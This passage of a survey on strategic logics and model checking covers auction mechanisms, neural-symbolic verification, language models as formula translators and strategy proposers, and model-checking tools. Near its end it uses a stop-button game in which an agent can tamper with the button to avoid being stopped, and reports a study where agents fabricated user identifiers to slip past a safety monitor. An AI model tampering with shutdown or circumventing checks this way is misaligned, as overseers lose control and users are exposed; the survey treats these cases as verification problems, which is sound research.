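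If the winner instead pays her own bid, the formula has the value −1, because a truthful bidder never gains anything. Replacing the comparison with a subtraction shows how serious the failure is, because the formula then gives the worst difference between truthful bidding and an alternative. This difference is 0 for the second-price auction and −0.6 for the first-price auction, where bidder 1, with a value of 0.8, could win with a bid of 0.2 if her rival also bids 0.2. Bouyer and colleagues point out that SL[F] can similarly express how far a set of strategies is from an equilibrium.

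### Auctions with several rounds

In a Dutch auction, the price starts high and falls step by step until someone accepts it. Maubert and colleagues model this with states that record the current price, who has the item, whether the auction is over, and every bidder's type. Each bidder sees everything except the others' types. A bidder can wait or accept, and a uniform strategy specifies the price at which she accepts, given her own value.

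Strategic logics suit auctions with several rounds because bidders can act on what happened in earlier rounds. Maubert and colleagues note that an earlier logic for voting rules allowed fully automatic checking but covered only single-round mechanisms. *Discounting in Strategy Logic* (2023) adds an operator that lowers a formula's value the longer it takes to be satisfied, which suits bidders who lose by waiting. *Reasoning about Human-Friendly Strategies in Repeated Keyword Auctions* (2022) studies repeated auctions for advertising space and limits bidders to natural strategies, the short lists of rules described earlier.

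A formula can use the knowledge operators to set a target for the seller's revenue. K_a applied to the highest type gives the largest amount that bidder a is sure someone would pay. If the bidders in the example value the item at 0.6 and 0.4 and know only their own values, these amounts are 0.6 and 0.4. The computer scientists Jing Chen and Silvio Micali designed a one-round auction whose equilibrium revenue exceeds the second-highest of these amounts minus a small ε. In an auction with several rounds, bidders may learn about each other during the auction, and a formula can state whether the target uses what they knew at the start or just before the end.

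When a formula only requires that some equilibrium exists, Maubert and colleagues check this separately for each combination of true values, so the equilibrium may depend on values that the bidders do not know. Suppose bidder 1 has a value of 0.8 in a Dutch auction whose price falls in steps of 0.2, and her rival plans to accept at his own value. Her best plan is to accept at 0.6 if his value is 0.6, and at 0.4 if it is 0.4. Each plan is part of an equilibrium, but she cannot tell which one to follow because she does not know his value.

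### Bidders who know only the odds

In a Bayesian mechanism, agents know the probabilities of each other's types but not the types themselves. *Formal Verification of Bayesian Mechanisms* (Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues, 2023) expresses such mechanisms in Probabilistic Strategy Logic (PSL). Each agent has one strategy for each of its own types, so the agent's behaviour cannot depend on the others' types. Formulas can refer to expected utility at three stages: before anyone knows any type (ex ante), when each agent knows only its own type (interim), and when all types are known (ex post).

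A Bayesian-Nash equilibrium is defined at the interim stage, when each agent knows its own type but only the probabilities of the others' types. In equilibrium, no agent of any type can raise its expected utility by changing its strategy. A mechanism is Bayesian incentive compatible if truthful reporting is such an equilibrium. This is weaker than strategy-proofness, because an agent may still gain by lying when the others make particular reports.

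The dAGVA mechanism, one of their examples, is truthful in this weaker sense but not individually rational. It charges agents according to the expected effects of their reports on others. Suppose a seller values an item at 0.4, and a buyer values it at 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability. They trade only if the buyer reports 0.8. The buyer always pays the seller 0.4, which is the expected value of trade to the buyer (half of 0.8). If she reports 0.8, she pays a further 0.4 for the seller's loss of the item. A buyer who values the item at 0.2 therefore pays 0.4 and receives nothing. Lying would increase her loss to 0.6, but she would lose nothing by staying out.

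Another example combines chance with two rounds. Bidders first decide whether to buy at a fixed price. If exactly one does, she gets the item at that price, and if several do, they compete in a second-price auction. If nobody does, the mechanism chooses the winner at random from the highest bidders. In equilibrium, only bidders whose value exceeds a threshold choose to buy immediately. Mittelmann and colleagues take this result from an earlier hand analysis and show how to write it in PSL.

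Their Dutch auction example appears to contain a mistake that a model checker could have caught. They claim that in a Bayesian-Nash equilibrium, the bidder with the highest value wins and pays her full value. Suppose the four values from 0.2 to 0.8 are equally likely and everyone accepts at their own value. Nobody then gains anything. If bidder 1's value is 0.8, she would do better to wait until the price falls to 0.6. She would still win unless her rival's value is also 0.8, so she would gain 0.2 with probability 3/4, or 0.15 on average.

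### Designing a mechanism from a formula

In *Automated Synthesis of Mechanisms*, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues reverse the task. The designer writes the requirements as an SL[F] formula, and an algorithm searches for a mechanism that satisfies it as well as possible. If the model's propositions can take only finitely many values, so can the formula. The algorithm goes through these values from highest to lowest, tests whether some mechanism gives the formula at least that value, and returns the first mechanism it finds.

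As with plain strategy logic, no such test exists for all formulas. One exists if the set of values is finite and the designer either fixes the available actions in advance or requires agents to take turns. Strategies must also have perfect recall, because the problem is undecidable for memoryless strategies even under these restrictions.

Mittelmann and colleagues illustrate the first case with a Japanese auction, in which the price rises until only one bidder remains. One rule requires the price to rise by a fixed step while the item is unsold and the price is below its limit. Other rules determine who wins and what the winner pays. The last rule requires that, for every combination of the bidders' true values, there is a Nash equilibrium whose outcome is efficient and individually rational. Mittelmann and colleagues prove that a mechanism can fully satisfy all the rules. Since the rules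 already describe most of a known auction, the example is more a test of the language than a discovery of a new mechanism.

Synthesis could be more useful when the aims conflict. A classic theorem shows that, in general, no mechanism for trade between a buyer and a seller who know only their own values can be efficient in equilibrium, individually rational and exactly budget-balanced. An SL[F] formula can instead specify the highest total value that the other requirements allow. But the formulas in these examples, like E-Nash, cover only the best equilibrium, so the agents may still reach a worse one. They also assume perfect information, so a synthesised auction may rely on bidders knowing each other's values.

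### Cost, proofs and learned mechanisms

The table shows the complexity of each task, where k is the number of nested blocks of strategy quantifiers.

| Task | Strategies | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Checking SL[F] | perfect recall | tower of k + 1 exponentials |
| Checking SL[F] with imperfect information and knowledge | memoryless | PSPACE-complete |
| Checking SL[F] with natural strategies | limited size | PSPACE-complete |
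| Checking PSL | memoryless | at most triply exponential memory in the formula, exponential in the model |
| Checking PSL | perfect recall | undecidable |
| Synthesis from SL[F], fixed actions or turns | perfect recall | tower of k + 1 exponentials |

The PSPACE results are less favourable than they look because they apply to explicit models, which can be very large. With ten bidders and 100 possible values each, the model needs 10²⁰ starting states. Synthesis for the two auction examples takes triply exponential time in the length of the formula. Mittelmann and colleagues argue that formulas are usually short, but the last rule of the Japanese auction has a separate part for each combination of values. With three bidders and ten possible values each, the rule has 720 parts, even if ties are excluded.

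The studies of verification, synthesis and the Bayesian case contain proofs and worked examples but no experiments. In *(Logic-based) Automated Mechanism Design*, a talk on the whole programme, Mittelmann, Maubert and colleagues (2024) list practical tools as future work. The journal version, *Formal verification and synthesis of mechanisms for social choice* (2025), presents generality as the approach's main advantage. Beutner and Finkbeiner built a related prototype for part of Hyper Strategy Logic.

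For a second-price auction, a hand proof is shorter and more general than model checking. A bidder's own bid determines whether she wins but not what she pays, which is the highest rival bid. Misreporting her value can therefore change her outcome only by making her lose an item worth more than its price or win one worth less. This argument covers any number of bidders and all possible values. The model checker covers only the values in the model, and its results can be misleading if the set of bids is coarse. In the example, if bidder 2 values the item at 0.6, he loses nothing by bidding 0.8, because he loses ties. If his rival could also bid 0.7, bidder 2 might win at that price and lose 0.1.

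Proof assistants such as Coq and Isabelle can check general proofs, but people have to guide them. *A Foundational Framework for the Specification and Verification of Mechanism Design* presents mech.v, a 6,000-line Coq library of mechanisms and their properties. Model checking is automatic once the model and formula are written. This matters most for new mechanisms with several rounds, where the hand proof may be long or unknown.

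Numerical optimisation is the main alternative for designing mechanisms. Researchers have used linear programming, evolutionary search and neural networks to find mechanisms that maximise revenue or another objective. Roger Myerson solved the revenue problem for a single item in 1981, but Curry, Chiang and colleagues (2020), in *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, note that decades of later work brought little progress beyond that. Learned mechanisms offer a way to approach these harder cases, but even when one performs well in training, participants may still gain from a lie that training did not find. *Methods and Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists incentive guarantees and the certification of learned mechanisms among the field's open problems. An SL[F] formula could state the missing incentive guarantee exactly, but checking it would require a finite model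 of the learned mechanism small enough to search.

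## Do these logics apply to neural networks and language models?

Like learned auctions, most systems that contain a neural network are hard to check because nobody has a small finite model of them. A model checker needs states, actions and transitions, which a network does not provide. Its inputs are usually real numbers, such as distances or pixel values, and its weights do not group them into a manageable number of cases. So far, researchers have made progress mainly by using a small network for one task within an agent and modelling everything else by hand.

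### Networks that perceive

*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) divides each agent into two parts. A neural network observes the surroundings and produces a percept, and ordinary program rules determine which actions are available given that percept. The modeller describes the surroundings with equations. Each agent has finitely many actions, but the system can have infinitely many states.

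For such systems, no algorithm can check every formula that has no time limit, such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩G safe. Akintunde and colleagues therefore use formulas with a fixed number of steps, such as ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xᵏ φ, which means that A can make φ true k steps from now.

Their method relies on the networks being built from ReLU units, which output y = max(0, x), where x is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. If x always lies between −M and M, four inequalities and a variable δ that must be 0 or 1 describe the unit exactly:

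y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ x + M(1 − δ), y ≤ Mδ.

If δ is 1, the inequalities force y to equal x. If δ is 0, they force y to be 0 and x to be at most 0. Linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers form a mixed-integer linear program, and standard solvers can determine whether it has a solution. The rules for actions and the equations for the surroundings become further constraints.

The checker searches for a starting state in which the claim is false. To refute ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X safe, it must find a state where every action of A has some reply that leads to an unsafe state. The program therefore contains one copy of the next state for each action of A, and more 0-or-1 variables to select the replies. If the program has no solution, the claim is true in every starting state within the given range, including the infinitely many that tests would not cover. The copies and the constraints for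 the networks multiply as the number of steps grows.

Akintunde and colleagues tested the method on two aircraft, each using VerticalCAS, a prototype collision-avoidance system. Every second, the system gives the pilot one of nine advisories, and the pilot has at most two accelerations to choose from. The system has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each network has seven hidden layers of 45 units, so evaluating a network once can require 315 δ variables.

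At the start, one aircraft is descending and the other, the intruder, is climbing, both at 5 feet per second. They have 25 seconds before they get too close horizontally. They are considered safe if their altitudes differ by more than 100 feet. The table shows how many seconds it takes to check whether the first aircraft's pilot can ensure safety after k steps, for four starting altitudes of the intruder relative to the first aircraft.

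| Steps | −30 feet | 10 feet | 50 feet | 90 feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 4.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 303 | 994 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 4 | over an hour | over an hour | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| 5 | over an hour | over an hour | 9.63 | 9.22 |

A second version of the method splits the problem into many smaller programs. It reduced the time for three steps at −30 feet to 59 seconds, but did not finish three steps within an hour at the other three altitudes.

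The longest successful checks cover only the first five of the 25 seconds, and the formula requires safety only at the last step. The semantics also does not require uniform strategies, so a positive answer does not mean the pilot would know which acceleration to choose.

Later work covers more kinds of agents but no longer checks strategic properties. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) handles systems with any number of identical agents by reducing the problem to a bounded number of agents, but it checks formulas in a bounded form of CTL. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) allows networks with memory and checks LTL formulas with and without time limits.

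### Regions where the network's output is constant

A classifier has infinitely many possible inputs but finitely many outputs, so its input space can be divided into regions where the output stays the same. *Strategy Synthesis for Zero-Sum Neuro-Symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2022) uses these regions to compute values for games with chance, in the tradition of PRISM-games and rPATL.

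In their example, two vehicles move in a square that has sides of length 4 and contains two parking spots. A classifier maps each position to one of 16 grid cells. The first vehicle's goal is to park without a crash, and the second's is to crash into it and stop it from parking. If both are heading for the same spot and the second appears closer, the first switches to a random spot, which makes the example probabilistic.

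The current cell is not enough to predict the next one. Suppose the cell boundaries along one side are at 1, 2 and 3, and a vehicle moves 0.5 to the right each step. A vehicle at 0.3 stays in the first cell, but one at 0.7 moves into the second. The algorithm therefore splits the first cell at 0.5. After enough splitting, all positions in a region lead to the same regions under each joint action, so the algorithm can treat the region as a single state. It then works backwards from the rewards, as PRISM-games does, and refines the regions as needed.

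Yan and colleagues also used a small trained network, with one hidden layer of 10 ReLU units, as the classifier. Its regions have irregular shapes instead of a grid layout. The researchers prove that the procedure converges to the value of the game, and their prototype found approximately optimal strategies for the vehicles.

The method assumes both players know the full state, so a vehicle's strategy may depend on its exact coordinates even though its network outputs only a cell. The objective is a discounted reward, not a temporal formula. With the example's discount factor of 0.6, a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.6 per cent of its value, so the result is of little use for a requirement that harm never occur. *Finite-horizon Equilibria for Neuro-symbolic Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2022) extends the approach to players whose goals are not opposed, over a fixed number of steps.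 An overview by the same research group, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022), lists temporal-logic goals without discounting or a time limit as an open problem.

### Language models as translators

Language models can help verify systems they are not part of, for example by writing the formulas. In *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026) created 1,100 pairs of English requirements and ATL or ATL* formulas. Two experts wrote the pairs by hand, and three annotators reviewed them. The researchers trained small open-weight models on 765 of the pairs, tested them on 218 others, and compared them with larger commercial models that were only prompted, with or without a few worked examples.

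| Model | No examples | With examples | Trained, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 0.275 | 0.417 | 0.818 |
| Qwen-Coder (7 billion parameters) | 0.298 | 0.463 | 0.844 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.611 | 0.843 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.694 | 0.856 | – |

Each number is the share of correct translations. The best small model and GPT-5.4 differ by much less than the sampling error of about 0.06. A small model can run on a company's own computers, which matters if the requirements are confidential.

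Accuracy was hard to measure because a correct formula may use different names from the reference formula. Another language model, Llama 3.3, therefore judged whether the meanings matched. Its verdicts matched those of human experts on 82 per cent of an audited sample that deliberately included many disputed cases. GPT-5.4's verdicts matched the experts' on only 57 per cent, mostly because it rejected harmless changes of name.

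The models had the most trouble with ambiguous sentences such as "Every rover can guarantee that it will never enter a hazardous area." This can mean that each rover can ensure its own safety alone, or that the rovers can keep all of them safe by acting as a group. The first reading implies the second, but the second doesn't imply the first. A correct answer had to include a formula for each reading. On 31 such sentences, GPT-5.4 scored 0.68 and the best small model scored 0.63.

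The translator is connected to the model checker VITAMIN, which rejects badly formed formulas but cannot check whether a well-formed one expresses what the user meant. For example, a user might write "O can always stop the machine" about the stop-button game. The formula ⟨⟨O⟩⟩F stopped is true in "run", because O can press the button immediately. But the user may have meant ⟨⟨∅⟩⟩G ⟨⟨O⟩⟩X stopped, which requires O to be able to stop the machine in the next step from every reachable state. This is false, because M and O can reach "harm", where the button no longer helps. If the translator produces the first formula, the model checker correctly reports that it is true, and the user may wrongly conclude that O can stop the machine from every reachable state.

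### Language models that propose strategies

A language model's errors matter less when a program can check its output. A strategy is often hard to find but easy to check, so a language model can guess one and a model checker can test it. *A Neuro-Symbolic Approach to Strategy Synthesis for Strategic Logics* (Aruta, Malvone and colleagues, 2026) applies this to natural strategies, the short lists of rules described earlier. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B receives a game, a goal and a size limit, and proposes a list of rules for each member of the coalition. The model checker VITAMIN accepts the proposal only if it achieves the goal within the limit. If it fails, the language model can be given an explanation of what went wrong and try again.

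The researchers built a dataset of 4,211 games by varying expert-written examples. They report 92 per cent accuracy on 1,411 test cases, with 41 false positives and 72 false negatives. They left out 51 further cases in which the model's answer was cut off.

The 41 false positives are proposals that VITAMIN rejected, so the system never accepted an incorrect strategy. In the false negatives, the language model found no strategy although ordinary ATL model checking showed that one existed. However, ATL does not apply the size limit, so some of these games may have no strategy that is short enough, in which case the language model's answer was correct.

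The exhaustive tool NatSTV took 0.8 seconds on a game with 6 states and 312.5 seconds on one with 12, and did not finish with 14. The new system took about 70 seconds with 6 states and about 200 seconds with 50 states, a coalition of 11 agents and a size limit of 100. This comparison is biased towards the new system in two ways. A higher size limit gives an exhaustive tool more strategies to search, but makes the task no harder for a system that needs to find only one. Also, a completed exhaustive search that finds nothing proves that no short strategy exists, but a language model's failure to find one does not.

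### Language models as agents

Suppose M in the stop-button game is a language-model agent that can run commands on a computer. The mixed-integer method is impractical for analysing M itself. It already had difficulty with a few steps of networks with 315 hidden units, and language models have billions of parameters and use operations that are not piecewise linear. So the modeller has to replace M with a much simpler description, which raises several problems.

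M's actions are texts and commands, which the modeller has to sort into a few types, such as "work" and "tamper". But a single command can do several things. If one command can both disable the button and cause harm, M can skip the state "tampering", and O loses its guarantee.

**States.** M's behavior depends on its prompt and everything it has read since. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs of 1,000 tokens. The modeller has to group these inputs or leave them out, but M may act differently on two inputs in the same group.

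**Propositions.** The model has to specify which states count as "harm". This is easy for a deleted file but hard for a misleading answer. A second language model could classify the answers, but it would make errors of its own.

A new version of M may behave differently after the same prompt, so a description based on records of the old version may be wrong.

How much these problems matter depends on the claim being verified. ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬harm covers every action M can take in the model, so the modeller does not have to predict which ones M will choose. The proof still holds after M is updated if the model already includes everything the new version can do. For a positive answer to carry over to the real system, the model must give M at least all the options it really has, and O no more control or information than it really has. Omitting one of M's options may hide a real danger, while including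 options M lacks may cause a false alarm.

However, a claim that depends on M's cooperation, such as ⟨⟨O,M⟩⟩G run, can be true even if this particular language model does not follow a strategy that keeps the machine running. Strategy logic can bind M to the strategy it actually uses, but the modeller would first have to describe that strategy, which is the original problem again.

Experience with safety filters suggests that it is easy to overlook some of an agent's options. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that handled transactions for users. A monitor blocked up to 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. The agents found other unsafe routes, such as making up user identifiers to get past authentication checks.

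Nobody appears to have verified an ATL or strategy-logic property of a system whose agents are language models. Dantas and colleagues reviewed 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents. The formal logics in these studies were temporal, such as LTL and CTL, and verification across several interacting agents remained an open problem. Albayaydh and Zhao knew of no work that had used this kind of model checking to verify that language-model agents follow a negotiation protocol. Their own software checks individual messages during the negotiation instead of running full model checking, because this is fast enough for live use.

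Two systems in the review could serve as starting points. AgentVerify places the language model inside a finite-state machine, lets it produce any permitted output, and checks LTL requirements on its memory, its tools and the points where a human must approve. This treats the language model much as ATL treats an opponent. AgentProof extracts a graph of possible steps from the software that coordinates the agents. It can check graphs with up to 5,000 nodes in under a second, and 55 per cent of the 18 workflows it checked failed a requirement for human approval.

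To turn such a graph into a concurrent game structure, a modeller would have to record which agent controls each choice and what that agent can observe. This works only if the possible steps are fixed in advance, but most deployed agents plan as they go. Dantas and colleagues report that existing verified systems handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while realistic software tasks can take hundreds.

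## Which tools exist, and what have they verified?

Most of the logics described so far have model checkers. The table lists the main tools for systems without probabilities. PRISM-games, described earlier, covers games with chance.

| Tool | Input | What it checks | Method | Latest sign of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOCHA | Reactive Modules | ATL with perfect information | mainly decision diagrams | 2001 paper on its successor, jMocha |
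| MCMAS | ISPL | ATL and knowledge, memoryless strategies | decision diagrams | release 1.3.0 |
| MCMAS-SLK, MCMAS-SL[1G] | ISPL | strategy logic with knowledge; one-goal strategy logic | decision diagrams | experimental versions, still on offer |
| STV | one automaton per agent | ATL with imperfect information, memoryless strategies | explicit states | new version in May 2026 |
| EVE | a simplified form of Reactive Modules, with an LTL goal per agent | LTL properties in some or all Nash equilibria | parity games | paper of October 2020 |
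| VITAMIN | concurrent game structures | ATL and many of its extensions | mainly explicit states | papers in May and June 2026 |
| ATL*AS | ISPL with final states | ATL* with perfect information | decision diagrams | paper of October 2025 |

In ISPL, the input language of MCMAS, the modeller describes each agent separately by specifying its local states, its actions, which actions it may take in each local state, and how its local state changes. MCMAS combines these descriptions into a global model.

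*MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) lets the user choose whether strategies must be uniform. Without that requirement, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G safe is true in the stop-button game even when O is blinded and cannot tell "run" from "tampering".

An undated web page of the VAS group at Imperial College London describes MCMAS as actively maintained. But SAIL, another Imperial site, offers a graphical interface for it that needs Java 7, which dates from 2011. SAIL's *Software* page labels the strategy-logic versions of MCMAS experimental, and in 2015 Lomuscio and colleagues called them unsupported.

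EVE solves the problems E-Nash, A-Nash and non-emptiness. It also treats bisimilar systems alike, meaning systems that behave the same because each can match the other's steps. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2020) points out that MCMAS and another tool, PRALINE, may find a Nash equilibrium in one of two bisimilar systems and none in the other, so a designer could get a different answer just by simplifying a model. EVE avoids this by defining strategies differently. According to *Nash Equilibrium and Bisimulation Invariance* (2018), the problem does not arise in two-player games with temporal goals. The 2020 paper is the newest on EVE's *Publications* list.

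VITAMIN's developers wanted a tool that others could extend. Ferrando and Malvone (2024), in *VITAMIN*, criticize MCMAS and STV because adding a new logic to either means changing the core of the program. Their tool, written in Python and usable through a web browser, keeps models, logics and checking algorithms in separate modules. It can guide a beginner through building a model, one question at a time. A comparison in their 2026 tutorial slides lists 16 logics or families of logics, and VITAMIN supports all of them at least partly except those with knowledge operators. The slides list decision diagrams and abstraction as future goals, so for now VITAMIN's strength is the range of logics it supports more than the size of the models it can check.

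### Decision diagrams

A tool that lists states one by one soon runs out of time or memory. A binary decision diagram instead represents a whole set of states as a graph. Each node tests one variable and has one exit for "true" and one for "false". Every route tests the variables in the same fixed order and ends in either "in the set" or "not in the set". The diagram keeps only one copy of any identical parts.

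A system with 30 yes-or-no variables has about 537 million states in which an even number of the variables are true. A binary decision diagram can represent all of these states with 59 nodes, one for the first variable and two for each of the others, because all that matters at each point is whether the number of true variables so far is even or odd.

The order of the variables can greatly affect the diagram's size. Suppose two agents each store a 15-bit number, and the set contains the states in which the numbers are equal. If the diagram tests the bits in pairs, one from each agent, it has 45 nodes. If it tests all of the first agent's bits before any of the second's, it needs a separate branch for each of the 32,768 possible numbers and has more than 98,000 nodes.

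Lomuscio and colleagues tested MCMAS on a puzzle about a race with 40 horses. It took 224 seconds with one variable ordering and had not finished after 24 hours with another. With the faster ordering, the 35-horse version took ten times as long as the 40-horse version, because the larger model had a more regular structure.

The algorithms for ATL suit decision diagrams because they already work with sets. To compute Pre(A, Z), ATL*AS first finds every pair of a state and a joint action of A for which some reply by the other agents leads outside Z. It then removes these pairs and keeps the states that still have an action. In the earlier computation for O alone with the set {run, tampering}, the only remaining pair is the state "run" with the action of waiting.

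### Bounds and abstraction

With imperfect information, searching for a uniform strategy may take too long. STV can instead compute the two approximations used earlier for the Selene voting protocol. The upper bound, which gives the coalition perfect information, can only refute a formula. The lower bound can only confirm one, so it must avoid combining choices that cannot belong to the same uniform strategy. For one agent, the algorithm can do this by grouping the states that look alike to the agent and choosing one action for each group that works in every state of the group.

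The blinded O shows all three possible results from "run":

- G ¬harm is true, because pressing works in the whole block {run, tampering}.
- F caught is false, because O could not guarantee it even with perfect information.
- G safe stays undecided. No single action works in the whole block, but an O with perfect information would succeed. (The correct answer, as shown earlier, is "false".)

Abstraction makes the model smaller by merging states. In an ordinary check that nothing bad happens on any path, the simplified model may add behaviour but must not remove any. For strategic claims, whether it may add or remove behaviour depends on whose behaviour it is.

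Suppose the modeller takes the original game, where O sees everything, and merges "run" and "tampering" into one state, "on". If O waits in "on", the next state may be "on" or "harm", and the merged model does not determine which. If the modeller lets O choose, O can keep the machine in "on" forever, although in the original game M could prevent that by tampering. To confirm that a coalition has an ability, the abstraction must therefore let the opponents settle every such uncertainty and give the coalition only actions available in all the merged states. To refute an ability, it must instead settle every doubt in the coalition's favour, because a coalition that fails even then also fails in the original game.

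With "on" as a single state, ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G ¬harm holds in the pessimistic version because O can press, which confirms the formula. The formula ⟨⟨O⟩⟩G safe fails in the pessimistic version but holds in the optimistic one, so the result is again undecided. Splitting "on" back into its two parts shows that this formula is true. Refinement methods automate such splitting and divide only the states that caused the uncertainty.

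A modeller who has built a smaller version of a model by hand can use STV to check whether the two are equivalent for a given coalition. *STV+Reductions* (Kurpiewski, Pazderski and colleagues, 2021) notes that the tool can check a proposed correspondence between the two models in polynomial time, while finding one automatically is at least as hard as the original verification. *STV+AGR* (2022) adds the assume-guarantee reasoning described earlier.

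### Systems without a common clock

In a concurrent game structure, all agents act at every tick of a common clock. Robots in a factory or voters in an election don't act in step like this, so STV models each agent as a separate automaton. An agent can take private steps at any time, but a shared step happens only when all the agents involved take it together.

Such models grow quickly because they include every order in which agents can take private steps. If ten agents each take one private step, there are 3,628,800 orders and 1,024 states, one for each combination of agents that have already moved. When the order doesn't affect the property, checking one order, with 11 states, is enough. Partial-order reduction removes redundant orders automatically. The user has to specify the coalition and the relevant propositions, since the reduction must preserve whatever affects them. The formula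 also cannot use the next-step operator X, because the reduced model skips steps.

Jamroga, Penczek and Sidoruk (2020), in *Strategic Abilities of Asynchronous Agents*, found that their earlier semantics for asynchronous systems gave wrong answers. In their example, the steering chair of a conference planned during an epidemic can either call it off or tell the general chair to proceed. If it proceeds, the general chair and the organising chair decide together whether to meet on site or online.

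One problem is deadlock. If the general chair insists on meeting on site and the organising chair insists on meeting online, no shared step is possible. The earlier semantics considered only infinite paths, so this deadlock did not count against the two chairs' strategy. A strategy could therefore succeed by blocking every path on which it would have failed.

Fairness assumptions can have a similar effect. If the model excludes every path on which a step stays possible forever but never happens, it also excludes paths on which an agent declines that step as part of its strategy.

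The third problem is control over shared steps. The steering chair should be able to decide that the conference goes ahead, while the general chair only receives the message. But "proceed" is a shared step, so the general chair could block it by refusing to take part.

Jamroga and colleagues repaired the semantics by adding silent steps for blocked systems, letting an agent offer several steps and leave the choice to others, and adjusting the fairness conditions. They proved that partial-order reduction still works under the repaired semantics. Anyone using an asynchronous tool should check which semantics it implements, because without these repairs a tool may give a positive answer only because of a deadlock.

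### The ATL*AS experiments

Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli tested ATL*AS on a desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. They compared it with MCMAS-SL[1G] on a scheduler that shares one resource among several processes. The property was that each process can ensure that whenever it waits, it eventually gets the resource or gives up.

| Processes | States | Time with MCMAS-SL[1G] | Time with ATL*AS |
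|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 0.2 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 3 | 21 | 4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| 4 | 49 | 3.9 minutes | 3.2 seconds |
| 5 | 113 | 72 minutes | 6.9 seconds |
| 6 | 257 | 16.9 hours | 21.4 seconds |

With six processes, the older tool took about 61,000 seconds, some 2,800 times as long as ATL*AS. Garcia de Blas Garcia-Alcalde and Belardinelli attribute the speedup to smaller automata, a faster algorithm for parity games, and ATL* being a simpler logic than SL[1G].

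Many systems, such as games with a fixed number of rounds, end after finitely many steps. For these, ATL*AS can use ordinary finite automata instead of parity automata. One test checked whether an agent could ensure that a counter reaches its maximum. The version of the program that listed states explicitly took over 27 hours for nearly 500,000 states, while the version that used decision diagrams handled more than 3 million in under an hour and a half. The algorithm for infinite paths was often several orders of magnitude slower than those for finite paths.

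Formula length was a tighter limit than model size. In a model with only about 1,000 states, the formula required a series of counter values to occur. Running time grew steadily up to 11 values and exponentially from 12. With 19 values, all three programs that translate formulas into automata ran out of resources.

The most realistic test was a simulated network with five servers, one attacker and two defenders who share a budget. The attacker can scan a server, break in and gain administrator rights. The defenders can monitor servers, remove intruders or restore a machine, and each of these actions uses part of the budget. The checks took less than an hour even though the model had more than a million states.

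ATL*AS then found the smallest budget with which the defenders could guarantee the outcome ⟨⟨D₁,D₂⟩⟩FG ¬compromised after ten steps. It depended on how they turned warning signs into a level of suspicion:

| Rule for judging suspicion | Minimum budget |
|---|---|
| Proportional: weigh the signs by danger, on a normalised scale | 10 |
| Aggressive: assume the worst after any critical sign | 12 |
| Conservative: weigh the signs by danger, with fixed thresholds | 14 |
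| Diversity: count the different kinds of sign | 14 |

These budgets may be too low for real defenders. The model limits a defender's actions according to its level of suspicion, but the defender may still choose among the permitted actions as if it saw the whole network. The formula is also a weak test for data theft. On a finite path, FG ¬compromised requires only that the last state is uncompromised, so the defenders succeed even if they restore a server only after the attacker has copied its files.

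### The record on realistic systems

The largest models checked for strategic properties have a few million states:

| System | States | Tool | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity sharing, seven households | 6,241,312 | PRISM-games | a published protocol |
| Counter | over 3 million | ATL*AS | an artificial benchmark |
| vVote, three voters | 1,717,232 | PSTV | a real election system, simplified |
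| Network defence | over 1 million | ATL*AS | a simulated network |

Of these, vVote is the closest to a system in use, since the Australian state of Victoria used it in its 2014 election. Kamiński, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2026), in *PSTV*, checked whether a voter who votes for candidate 1 can keep her uncertainty about how the system recorded her vote to at most one bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. With three voters, the ordinary version of this property was false, and checking it took 80 seconds. The version that required success with probability 0.9 was true for one and two voters, but the check for three voters did not finish within three hours. The computer had 991 gigabytes of memory, so a more powerful machine is unlikely to make it feasible to check a real electorate.

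MCMAS has handled larger models, but the best-documented ones were used to check formulas about what agents know. Lomuscio and colleagues report that it analysed models of web services with up to 10¹² states. In the case they describe in detail, a software purchase with about a million states, one formula was that a client who keeps to the contract knows that either the system is correctly installed or someone will pay a penalty.

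Their strategic examples are puzzles. In one, prisoners who can communicate only through a light switch must work out when all of them have visited a room. The model already contained the known solution, so MCMAS only had to check it. The puzzle has 100 prisoners, but the largest reported model has 25 and took 1.7 to 2.4 hours, depending on the variable ordering.

However, a model's size is a poor measure of its usefulness. The clearest practical results are still the attacks that MOCHA found on a published contract-signing protocol, using a model with only four signers. Researchers have also modelled a prototype collision-avoidance system and a company's rocket, with the limits described earlier.

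The tools' papers and web pages describe research projects, teaching and case studies, but no company that routinely checks strategic properties of its products. In *Don't Trust Your Agents, Verify Them*, Ferrando and Malvone (2026) write that practical adoption remains limited because modelling is difficult, tools are inflexible and there is no complete workflow. Their tutorial slides discuss failures such as the 2010 stock-market flash crash and the fatal 2018 accident with an Uber test car as reasons for strategic verification, not as systems that VITAMIN has checked.

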